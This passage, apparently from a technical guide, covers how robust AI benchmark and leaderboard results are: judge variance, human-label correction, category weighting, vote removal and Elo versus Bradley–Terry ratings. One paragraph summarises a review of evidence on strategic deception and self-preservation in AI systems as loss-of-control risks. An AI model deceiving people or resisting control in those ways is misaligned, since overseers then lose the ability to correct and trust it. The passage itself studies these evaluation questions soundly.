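Yorke measured this on Arena-Hard by varying three parts of the judge's instructions, with two options for each. The judge used either the standard criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave the verdict alone. The instructions either described the task as coding assistance or did not describe it. Yorke ran each of the eight combinations at least twice. Reruns of the default set-up changed 21.2% of outcomes.

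The rate of change between two set-ups includes this instability, so Yorke subtracts the average of their own rerun rates:

excess = (disagreement between set-ups) − ½ (rerun disagreement of the first + rerun disagreement of the second)

| Change from the default | Outcomes changed | Average rerun disagreement | Excess | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
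| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Verdict alone | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |
| Accuracy first, verdict alone | 46.6% | 11.6% | 35.0 points | −3.96 |

A little algebra explains why the average is the right thing to subtract. Suppose that on one prompt the first set-up returns a win, a tie or a loss with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, and the second with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃. Two runs of the first set-up disagree with probability 1 − Σq², two runs of the second with probability 1 − Σr², and one run of each with probability 1 − Σqr. The excess is then

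½ Σ (q − r)²

The excess is zero when the two set-ups have the same probabilities and positive otherwise, even if they favour the same system and differ only in how consistent they are. For example, if one judge calls a win 60% of the time and a tie 40%, and another always calls a win, the excess is 16 points. The set-ups that returned only a verdict were much more consistent than the default, with rerun rates of 2.0% to 7.0%, so part of their excess comes from that consistency.

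The choice of baseline matters most in such cases. For the verdict-alone set-up, the excess would be 20.5 points if an evaluator subtracted only the default's rerun rate, and 36.0 points if they subtracted only the verdict-alone set-up's own rate. An evaluator therefore has to rerun both set-ups.

Many individual verdicts can change while the overall score barely moves. In earlier runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the score by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19 percentage points more than rerunning the default did. This swap hardly matters for a claim about which of two systems is better overall, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the individual verdicts as training data or to flag unsafe responses.

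The verdicts that change are mostly close ones. On a rerun of the default, 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as an exact tie changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome across all 17 runs.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong, and its errors may favour one system. Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade some of the same responses and reporting how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement is high, the researchers run their statistics on the judge's scores as though people had given them.

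Arawjo finds that this is unsafe. In simulations, for many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Some risk also remained for right-or-wrong scores.

A likely reason is that a measure of agreement counts the judge's errors but doesn't show which system they favor. Suppose two systems are equally good and each gets 70% of 1,000 responses right. The judge's only errors are to pass 50 of A's wrong responses, perhaps because A writes more confidently. The judge and the human then agree on 97.5% of responses, and Cohen's kappa is 0.94, which most researchers would call almost perfect. Yet the judge puts A ahead by 75% to 70%, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference. A study like this would report a significant difference about 70% of the time, and collecting more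 responses would make the mistake more likely. A careless judge that made random errors would do less damage, because the noise would widen the interval.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades to correct the result. The judge scores all N responses, and people grade a random sample of n. The corrected average is

(average judge score on all N) + (average of human score minus judge score on the n)

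For example, a judge passes 80% of 1,000 responses. People grade 100 of those responses and pass 72, while the judge passed 80 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 points from its overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

The uncertainty now has two sources, the judge's scores on all the responses and the estimated correction. Its variance is approximately

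Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

If the judge wrongly passed 10 of the 100 responses and wrongly failed 2, the margin is 7 points. The human grades alone would give 72% with a margin of 9 points, so including the judge's scores narrows the margin. The judge's scores alone would give 80% with a margin of only 2.5 points, but that interval is centered on a score that is too high.

The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's scores and the human grades. A refinement of the method gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores the judge. With the best weight and many ungraded responses, the variance is about 1 − ρ² times what the human grades alone would give. Arawjo advises that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which is like having two-thirds more human grades, and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. Choosing the weight from a small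 sample is unreliable, so Arawjo's software adjusts it towards a safer value and reports nothing when there are fewer than 15 human grades.

To compare two systems, people have to grade a sample of responses from both, and the evaluator uses those grades to correct the difference between the systems' scores. In the example of the two equally good systems, the human grades would show that the judge scored only A too high. The sample has to be random and exclude any responses the evaluator used to tune the judge's instructions, since the judge will look more accurate on those. With 50 cases, people can grade all 100 responses, so the method is more useful for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of cases.

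### Strict and generous marking

Prediction-powered inference treats human grades as the truth, but careful graders can reasonably disagree on some rubric questions, such as whether an explanation is adequate or an experiment is realistic. In these cases, the evaluator can score all the doubtful responses twice, once strictly and once generously.

Suppose graders have doubts about four of A's right answers and one of B's, and about two wrong answers from each system. Strict marking lowers A's score from 38 to 34 and B's from 33 to 32. Generous marking gives A 40 and B 35. A leads both times. B wins, by 35 to 34, only if the graders are strict with A and generous with B. Applying the same standard to both systems would not produce that result, but biased graders might. This is a good reason not to tell graders which system wrote each response.

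Reviews of evidence face the same problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the property's full range and applied to real deployment. They rated each study on each criterion as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating became the final one.

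The marks then determined a verdict. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". If most marks were cautions, the evidence was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the findings. If most were reasonable, it was "highly" plausible or implausible. These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. One disputed mark can change a study's label, and when a property has only a few studies, it can change the overall verdict too.

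Changing how answers were scored could reverse the verdict on situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The main verdict was "weakly implausible". Conservative scoring made it "highly implausible", while generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so these verdicts don't describe current models.

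Conservative scoring led to a more confident verdict, probably because it discounted two of the studies but not the strongest one. The strongest study found evidence against situational awareness, while the other two found evidence for it but could not rule out that the models had memorised the answers. A regulator worried about missing a danger might consider the generous scoring more cautious. Uuk and colleagues say that the line between "caution" and "insufficient" is especially subjective, and the verdict on situational awareness depends on where the raters draw it.

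## Changing how much each case counts

A's 10-point lead over B comes from giving every case the same weight, which leaves the short cases with 60% of the total.

### Equal weight for what?

An evaluator can give equal weight to each case, to each category of case or, when a score combines several benchmarks, to each benchmark. Suppose the 30 short cases form one benchmark and the 20 long ones form four benchmarks of five cases each.

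| Equal weight for each | Share of short cases | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 60% | 76% | 66% | 10 points |
| Category | 50% | 72.5% | 65% | 7.5 points |
| Benchmark | 20% | 62% | 62% | 0 points |

All three rows use the same answers, and an evaluator could truthfully describe any of them as equal weighting.

Even when categories have equal weights, a category with more widely spread scores has more effect on the differences between models' averages. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on inputs of up to about a million tokens. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 28.6 points for retrieving information and 8.9 for understanding code. In a plain average of the two, a typical difference in retrieval would therefore count about three times as much as a typical difference in code.

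The same benchmark also weights scores by input length, though less visibly. Its designers measure most abilities at eight lengths, each double the one before, and take the area under the curve of score against length. They call their default weights uniform, but the stretch from 512,000 to a million tokens is so wide that it makes up half of the area, while the stretch from 8,000 to 16,000 makes up less than 1%. They tried two other weightings, and no model moved more than one place, but even the weighting that favoured short inputs put more than half of its weight on lengths above 256,000 tokens. Leaving out everything above 128,000 tokens moved seven of the 26 models at least two places and put Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top instead of Claude Opus 4.6.

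### The mix at which B overtakes A

Let w be the share of the weight on short cases. A leads by 20 points on short cases and trails by 5 on long ones, so

lead = 0.20w − 0.05(1 − w) = 0.25w − 0.05

A and B tie at w = 0.2, and A is ahead whenever short cases have more than 20% of the weight. A company can compare that figure with the share of short documents in its own work. If nine out of ten of its documents are long, short cases get 10% of the weight and B is slightly ahead.

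New cases could move this reversal point a long way. The standard error of the paired difference is 8.8 points on the short cases and 11.4 on the long ones, and for the weighted lead it is

SE² = w² SE(short)² + (1 − w)² SE(long)²

With equal weight on the two categories, A's lead is 7.5 ± 14 points. The interval excludes zero only when short cases have at least 78% of the weight. Any weight at which the interval includes zero could plausibly be the point where the lead reverses, so the true reversal point could be anywhere from 0% to about 77% weight on short cases.

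Uneven weights also make the sample less informative. If wᵢ is the weight of case i and the weights sum to 1, the sample is roughly as informative as 1/Σwᵢ² equally weighted cases. At the reversal point, each long case counts six times as much as a short one, so the 50 cases are only about as informative as 30 equally weighted ones.

With more categories, A's lead is the weighted sum of its leads in each of them:

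lead = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

If A is ahead in every category, it stays ahead under any weights. If A is behind in even one, some set of weights puts B ahead, and the evaluator has to ask whether any user would want those weights. To find A's lowest lead, the evaluator can give as much weight as is reasonable to the categories where A does worst against B. For example, if short cases make up between 40% and 80% of users' cases, checking those two ends is enough to show that A's lead is between 5 and 15 points.

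### Shifting one weight at a time

A benchmark with ten categories has too many possible mixes for most readers to think about at once. An evaluator can make the problem simpler by changing one category's weight and keeping the others in their existing proportions. If A leads by L across the other categories and by d in this one, the reversal point is

w = L / (L − d)

Suppose system A leads system B by 4 points outside coding and trails by 12 on coding. The systems tie when coding has 4/16, or 25%, of the weight. If coding currently has 10%, its weight would have to be multiplied by 2.5 for B to catch up. A table of these reversal points, one per category, lets readers look up the category they care about, but it can miss reversals that require two weights to change together.

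### Drawing the weights at random

Random weighting changes all the weights at once, which is more useful when there are many systems and any of them might take the lead. The weights usually come from the Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive weights that add up to 1. In Python's NumPy library, `numpy.random.default_rng().dirichlet([1]*6, 10000)` draws 10,000 sets of six weights. The evaluator recalculates the ranking for each set and counts how often the leader changes.

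The 1 in that command is the parameter α, which controls how much the weights vary. With K categories, each weight has a mean of 1/K and a standard deviation of √( (K − 1) / (K²(Kα + 1)) ). A large α keeps the weights close to equal. At α = 1, every set of weights is equally likely, including very lopsided ones. With six categories and α = 1, one category gets more than half the total weight in about 19% of draws.

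In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied this method to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for A and B with two categories.

| α | Standard deviation of each of six weights | Open LLM Leaderboard: another model leads | Invented evaluation: B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
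| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% | 44% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% | 20% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% | 2% |
| 10 | 5 points | 12% | 0.2% |

Twenty-three different models reached first place at α = 1. The usual leader ranked only 441st on MATH, so it predictably lost when mathematics got a large weight. Even in the last row, where the weights stayed fairly close to equal, the leader changed in one draw out of eight. The leader has many more ways to lose than A does because it has thousands of rivals instead of one.

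These percentages depend on α as well as on the scores, and none of them is the probability that another model is better. The same scores can produce a change of leader in 38% of draws or in 12%, and an evaluator who reports only one of these figures has chosen how fragile the result will look. It helps to pick α to match the weights that users might defend. The draws can also centre on unequal weights. For A and B, parameters of 6 and 4 centre them on the original 60:40 mix, and B then leads in 0.3% of draws.

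### Leaving out one component

Removing a component sets its weight to zero and divides its original weight among the rest. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the leader fell to fourth. The rest of the ranking hardly changed. About 97% of model pairs kept the same order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. A claim about which model was best was therefore much less robust than a claim about which ten were best.

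MMLU-Pro and BBH, two of the six benchmarks, rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96), so giving each an equal share in effect counts one ability twice. Sha and Zhao estimate that the six scores contain only about as much separate information as two, and describe this as an upper bound. Checking for near-duplicates is worthwhile before debating weights.

Sometimes the components disagree so much that no weighting represents them all. If two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Among 188 mostly well-known models, MATH and a reasoning benchmark called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Among all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5 and the limit 0.87, largely because bigger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. Someone choosing between models of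 similar size would do better to look at the two scores separately.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for the task weights that would change a ranking most. They imagined mixing random labels into a task, which shrinks all the gaps between models on it and so has the same effect as lowering its weight. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst combination they found reversed the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, a set of language tasks that agree much more with one another, it reversed 11%. These are extreme cases, since the search could cut a task's weight to 1% of its original value. But across seven benchmarks, the more the tasks disagreed, the more the ranking depended on their weights, so a ranking that stays the same under any weighting may simply come from tasks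 that all measure the same thing.

### A lead in every component

Some results don't depend much on the weights. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (Nova-Silicon, 2026) compared Nova-Silicon's own system, Nova-SI, with general-purpose AI agents at arranging the large blocks of a computer chip. The score combined timing (50%), wiring congestion (35%), wire length (10%) and use of space (5%). Nova-SI averaged 57.97 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the other agents, averaged 31.17.

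The team tried all 81 combinations of halving, keeping or doubling each of the four weights, and Nova-SI's lead stayed between 23.0 and 27.4 points. When the team removed parts of the score one at a time, in 14 different ways, the lead ranged from 17.0 to 28.9 points. The team also kept the weights fixed and changed seven of the scales that convert physical measurements into scores. Nova-SI led by at least 22.3 points in all 2,187 combinations, although some weaker agents changed rank.

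These counts are less impressive than they seem, because Nova-SI's average was better than GPT-6 Astra's on all four components, so reweighting was unlikely to put it behind. The component averages are more informative than the 81 recalculations.

The recalculations also don't account for chance. They compare eight layouts from Nova-SI with four from GPT-6 Astra, and one of Astra's scored higher than six of Nova-SI's. If the layouts are treated as independent runs, a t-interval for the lead is about 27 ± 33 points. Nova-Silicon acknowledges that its checks don't establish statistical significance, and that the design was available while it was developing the system.

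### Averages that punish a weak category

The chip score multiplies its components together instead of adding them up, which makes it a geometric mean. For K equally weighted scores, the common averages are

- arithmetic: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / K
- geometric: (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/K)
- harmonic: K / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₖ)

An arithmetic mean lets a gain in one category offset an equal loss in another. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 40 to 80. The harmonic mean is closer to the lowest score than either, and some evaluators use the lowest score alone. The table gives short and long cases equal weight.

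| Average | A | B | A leads if short cases have more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 72.5 | 65.0 | 20% of the weight |
| Geometric | 70.4 | 64.8 | 26% |
| Harmonic | 68.3 | 64.6 | 32% |
| Lowest score | 55.0 | 60.0 | Never |

A's worst category is worse than B's, so A's lead shrinks as the average emphasizes low scores more. All four rows are cases of one formula, (Σwₖsₖᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, p close to 0 the geometric, p = −1 the harmonic and a very large negative p the lowest score. The choice of average therefore has a reversal point too. With equal weights, B overtakes A when p falls below about −3.4.

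The right average depends on whether a strength in one category can make up for a weakness in another. Strong results elsewhere can probably make up for poor results on long documents at a helpdesk that can send those documents to a person, but not at a company that has to process every document automatically. Geometric and harmonic means need care when scores are near zero, because a single zero makes the overall score zero however good the rest are.

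*ATLAS* uses a harmonic mean of three category scores so that one bad category pulls a model down. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper misprints this as 50.6). Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean made little difference to the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.995 with the original and no model moving more than three places. Using the lowest category score instead moved one model seven places. The high correlations are weaker support for a claim about two particular models. The 26 models' scores ranged from 33 to 78 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so the correlations would stay high even if neighbouring models swapped places, and the top two were only 0.7 points apart.

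### How a third system can swap the other two

Averaging scores is awkward when they are in different units, such as percent accuracy and seconds. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using only ranks. A common choice is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons a system wins against other systems across all tasks.

Suppose A beats B in three of five categories, which gives A a win rate of 60% and B 40%. The evaluator then adds a system C, which is worse than B in all five categories but better than A in the two that A lost. A now wins 6 of its 10 comparisons. B wins 7 of 10 because it beats C in every category, so B takes first place even though neither A nor B has changed. Average scores don't have this problem, since adding C doesn't change the averages of A and B.

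Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie with 10 wins each, but adding a fourth model changes their totals to 16 and 19. They also tested eleven real rankings based on win rates. For each one, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the group whose addition would most change the order at the top. In more than half of the rankings, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the list. Because these groups were chosen to change the order as much as possible, an ordinary new model would usually change it less.

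A better formula can't remove the problem altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. Applied to benchmarks, the conditions are that the method always produces a consistent ranking, that no single task determines the result, that a model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall, and that the order of two models depends only on how those two rank on each task.

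Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of votes. They treat measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as the voters. Their data come from HELM, which records these measures for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU.

They first confirmed that the problem is common. Adding one model swapped a pair of others in 44 of the 57 subjects. On high-school world history, for example, they ranked 15 models by average rank on the three measures and then added a sixteenth, Llama 2. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. It therefore pushed Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-3.5, down a place on running time, and this moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the overall ranking.

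Their alternative is pairwise majority, which puts system A above system B if more measures favour A than B. Other systems can't affect that result, but the pairwise results may form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. This happened on formal logic, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length.

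Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues describe three patterns that rule out such circles:

- The models can be put in a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it.
- Any group of models can be split in two so that every measure ranks one part entirely above the other, though measures may disagree about which part is on top.
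- No two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

The first two patterns also require an odd number of measures. At least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested. If none holds, an evaluator can check directly whether the majority results form a ranking. If they don't, the evaluator can report the model that beats all the others, if there is one, or otherwise the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a set of 80 data sets for simpler prediction methods, only 4 data sets had one of the patterns, but 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave a clear winner.

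Majority voting works best for short lists of models. With three measures, the share of consistent majority rankings fell from 98% for three models to 80% for nine, and leaderboards often have hundreds of models. Majority voting also ignores the size of a difference. A model that is slightly faster and briefer beats one that is far more accurate, unless the evaluator gives accuracy extra votes. If the only votes were one for short cases and one for long cases, A and B would tie, even though A's lead on the short cases is four times B's lead on the long ones.

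One advantage of win rates is that they can be harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) found that a developer would usually have to train a model on more of a benchmark's tasks to reach first place by win rate than by average score.

### Dropping the cases that matter most

An evaluator can also remove cases, which sets their weight to zero, and find the smallest number whose removal would change the conclusion. In the invented evaluation, only A was right on 9 cases and only B was right on 4. Removing 5 of A's 9 cases produces a tie, and removing 6 puts B ahead.

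For a plain comparison of accuracy, this number adds no information beyond the size of the gap. Removing the right 10% of cases always erases a 10-point lead, and removing the right 1% erases a 1-point lead. The check is more useful when the result comes from a statistical model, where the effect of a single case is hard to see.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a fast version for such models and used it to show that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse some prominent results in economics, even ones with small standard errors. They were concerned that real data always have gaps, because some people can't be reached or their answers get lost.

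Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates every model's strength from all the votes at once. Their data set had 57,477 votes, and just two of them can be removed in about 1.65 billion ways, so trying every combination soon becomes impossible as more votes are removed.

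The shortcut gives each vote a weight that can vary smoothly, and calculates how fast the gap between two models changes as that weight falls from 1. This rate is the vote's influence. The method adds up the largest influences that favour the leader until their total exceeds the gap.

For A and B, the approximation underestimates the effect of removing cases. A's lead is the average of the case-by-case differences dᵢ, and the influence of case i on it is (dᵢ − lead)/n. For a case that only A got right, that is (1 − 0.10)/50, or 1.8 points. By this estimate, removing five such cases would cut the lead from 10 points to 1, but the lead actually falls to zero, because each removal also makes the remaining cases count for more. Huang, Shen and colleagues deal with this by removing the votes they have found and fitting the model again, so any reversal they report is real, although the method can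 miss others.

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, the new leader had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results like these have the most influence on the models' estimated strengths.

| Ranking | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
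| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. But MT-bench also has only six models, and the gap between the top models strongly affects how easily the leader changes, so this comparison can't establish that expert judges are the reason. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, a 2026 conference paper, also reports that adding, removing or reversing under 1% of votes can change the leader on Chatbot Arena and six other data sets.

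### Why this is not sampling error

Worst-case removal deliberately takes out cases that favour A, while a confidence interval allows for cases that happened to favour A by luck. If someone removed five of the 50 cases at random, the chance of picking five that only A got right would be about 1 in 17,000.

The two measures also respond differently to more data. Suppose A leads by 1 point on 100,000 cases, and the systems disagree about as often as before. The interval is roughly 1 ± 0.3 points, which is strong evidence that A is better on cases of this kind, but removing a well-chosen 1% of cases would still produce a tie. With a million cases, the interval would narrow to ± 0.1 points, while the share of cases to remove for a tie would still be 1%.

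In each of 100 trials, Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575. The leader stayed the same in 77 of them. In the eight other data sets they tested, including basketball and tennis results, the leader never changed. They also tried giving models with overlapping intervals the same rank, to allow for sampling error. Under that ranking, removing 29 Chatbot Arena votes changed which models shared first place.

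A leader that loses its place in 23 of 100 random removals was already nearly tied, so the two-vote result mostly confirms what an interval would also show. Nobody would discard only the evidence for one side, either. The check matters more when an interval shows a clear lead but a few cases produce most of it, since those cases may be mislabelled, duplicated or unlike anything users would ask. The method identifies these cases so the evaluator can read them. For A and B, the evaluator would read the 9 cases that only A got right and check the answer key for each.

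## Changing the order of the cases

System A scores 76% regardless of the order of the 50 cases, because reordering the case scores doesn't change their average. But order can change the result if the scoring method gives later cases more weight, the system remembers earlier cases, or the evaluation stops before running all 50.

### Ratings that change after every result

Some leaderboards treat each comparison between two systems as a match and update a running rating for both. The best-known method is Elo, which comes from chess. Before a match, A's expected score is

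E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K limits how far one match can move a rating. Chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

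In the invented evaluation, the 13 cases that separate A from B can serve as matches, leaving out the 37 ties. Suppose both systems start level, K is 32 and A's nine wins come first. The first win opens a gap of 32 points. The second is slightly more expected, so it adds only 29. After nine wins, A leads by 206 points. B's first win is then unexpected, so it cuts the gap by 49, and after B's fourth win A is only 31 points ahead. If B's four wins come first instead, A finishes 156 points ahead.

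| Method | B's wins last | Average over all orders | B's wins first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 32 | A by 31 | A by just under 100 | A by 156 |
| Elo, K = 64 | B by 42 | A by about 130 | A by 273 |
| Bradley–Terry | A by 141 | A by 141 | A by 141 |

Moving one of B's wins earlier always raises A's final rating, so the two outer columns show the extremes of that rating. The 13 results can come in 715 different orders. With K = 32, A finishes ahead in all of them. With K = 64, B finishes ahead in 11, or 1.5%.

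The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve as Elo, but its ratings are the ones that make the whole set of results most probable. If p is A's chance of winning a decisive case, the probability of these results is p⁹(1 − p)⁴, which depends on how many cases A and B each won but not on the order. It is highest at p = 9/13, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(9/4), or 141 points. That gap is still very uncertain. The Wilson interval for 9 wins out of 13 runs from 42% to 87%, which corresponds to anything from a 53-point lead for B to a 335-point lead for A.

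### Averaging over shuffles or fitting everything at once

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues examined this problem in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), when Elo was spreading from chess to language models. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, kept the results fixed and reshuffled their order up to 10,000 times. When the better model had a 60% chance of winning each match, the ratings were stable even in a single order. When its chance was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing. The average ratings stabilized after about 100 shuffles, so they recommended at least that many.

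Shuffling doesn't add evidence, though. A model with a 51% chance of winning each match will win fewer than half of 1,000 matches about a quarter of the time. When that happens, every shuffle reuses the same results, in which the weaker model won more matches.

The average also still depends on K. In another of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, a model had a 51% chance of beating one rival and usually lost to a much stronger one. Averaged over 100 shuffles, it finished 19 points behind the first rival with K = 1 and 8 points ahead with K = 16. This is probably because ratings change slowly with K = 1, so the strong model was still underrated and losing to it took away too many points. The standard errors with K = 1 were small, about half a point, because they measured only the variation between orders.

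In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had language models judge jokes written by nine models, one of which was also the main judge. They ranked the nine with Bradley–Terry and used Elo, averaged over ten shuffles, as a check. Between shuffles, a model's final Elo rating had a standard deviation of about 30 points on average and 37.5 at most. Ajayi and Mitra consider this small because the leaderboard's ratings span more than 200 points, but neighbouring models can be much closer together. On one benchmark, Bradley–Terry put Claude 3.5 Haiku 1.6 points ahead of HumorGen-7B, a small model trained to write jokes, while the averaged Elo put it 5 points behind. With a standard deviation of 30, an average over ten shuffles still has a standard error of about 9 points, so neither method separates these two models.

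The choice between the methods is less clear for predicting future votes. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared them on 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena. In sets of three models where the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, Bradley–Terry kept that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. But when they fitted the ratings to three quarters of the votes and predicted the rest, Elo did better, with an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 against 0.82. They attribute Elo's advantage to the uneven number of matches per model. On a smaller data set in which every model played about 500 matches, both methods scored 0.87.

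Bradley–Terry is the better default for claims about systems that stay the same throughout the evaluation, because it requires no K-factor, starting rating or shuffling of the matches. Elo gives more weight to recent matches, which makes more sense for a chess player who is improving or a hosted model that its provider keeps changing. If the model's versions are known, however, rating each one separately is a more direct solution.

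Bradley–Terry also has weaknesses. If A had won all 13 decisive cases, its estimated lead would be infinite, so the evaluator would have to add a few imaginary results or use another method that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle. The model also assumes that one number per system explains every match-up. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested that assumption on eight data sets, including Chatbot Arena, chess and tennis, and rejected it on all eight.

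### Who played whom

Neither shuffling the matches nor using a fit that ignores their order can correct a bad choice of opponents. Tang and colleagues show that when every pair of systems is equally likely to meet, Bradley–Terry ranks them by their average win rate. When pairings are arbitrary, both Elo and Bradley–Terry can get the ranking wrong even with unlimited matches.

Suppose, for example, that system W would beat system X 55% of the time, but the two never meet. W plays only Y and wins 60% of those matches, while X plays only Z and wins 80%. Y beats Z 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry puts W 70 points above Y and Y 35 above Z, so W is 105 points above Z. It puts X 241 points above Z, and therefore 136 points above W. The ranking is wrong because W's advantage over Y is smaller than a single scale of strength would predict. Shuffling can't reveal the mistake because every shuffle contains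 the same matches.

Ajayi and Mitra's results also show the effect of pairings. When all nine models played each other on all 400 prompts of one benchmark, 14,400 matches in total, HumorGen-7B came third. They then used only 3,200 matches, chosen by a scheduler that prefers opponents of similar standing. HumorGen-7B fell to sixth although it won 64% of its matches, while a model that won 48% came third. This isn't necessarily an error, because Bradley–Terry allows for the strength of opponents, but fewer matches also leave more room for chance. The only way to tell whether the new ranking is wrong is to play some of the missing matches.

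An evaluator can check for this problem by counting the direct comparisons between each pair of systems. If two systems have few, and most of the evidence about how they differ comes from their comparisons with other systems, the best remedy is to compare them directly more often. When all systems attempt the same cases, as A and B did, every pair can be compared directly on every case.

### Systems that remember earlier cases

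Some AI agents keep notes on completed tasks and consult those notes during later tasks. The agent's average score then depends on the order of the tasks, because each task can change how the agent handles the next. Reordering the recorded scores won't show this effect, because the agent would have written different notes and given different answers if the tasks had come in a different order.

In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of case order on a small helper model that tries to predict what an agent will see next, so that the next step can begin early. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text, a helper with memory predicted correctly 38.0% of the time when similar tasks were grouped together, 40.0% in the default order and 42.4% when the tasks were shuffled. Without memory, its accuracy stayed between 15.5% and 16.3%. These figures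 measure only the helper's predictions, which don't affect the agent's success.

The 4.4-point spread is probably not just noise, because three copies of the helper in the same run scored between 40.0% and 41.5%. But Li and colleagues tried only one random shuffle, and copies within a run may differ less than complete reruns would.

In their HotpotQA tests, an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The best memory design beat the agent without memory by at least 7 points in all three orders. The most elaborate design did best in the default and shuffled orders, but when similar questions were grouped together, a simpler one beat it, 27.5% to 25.8%. The claim that memory helps is much better supported than the claim that the most elaborate design is best.

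Grouping similar tasks can also help. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a stream of more than 12,000 tasks from ten environments, including household tasks, web shopping and tool use, and then tested them on nine of the ten. With GPT-4o-mini, their memory method scored 44.13 when the stream was grouped by environment and 39.63 when it was in random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.02 and 44.34.

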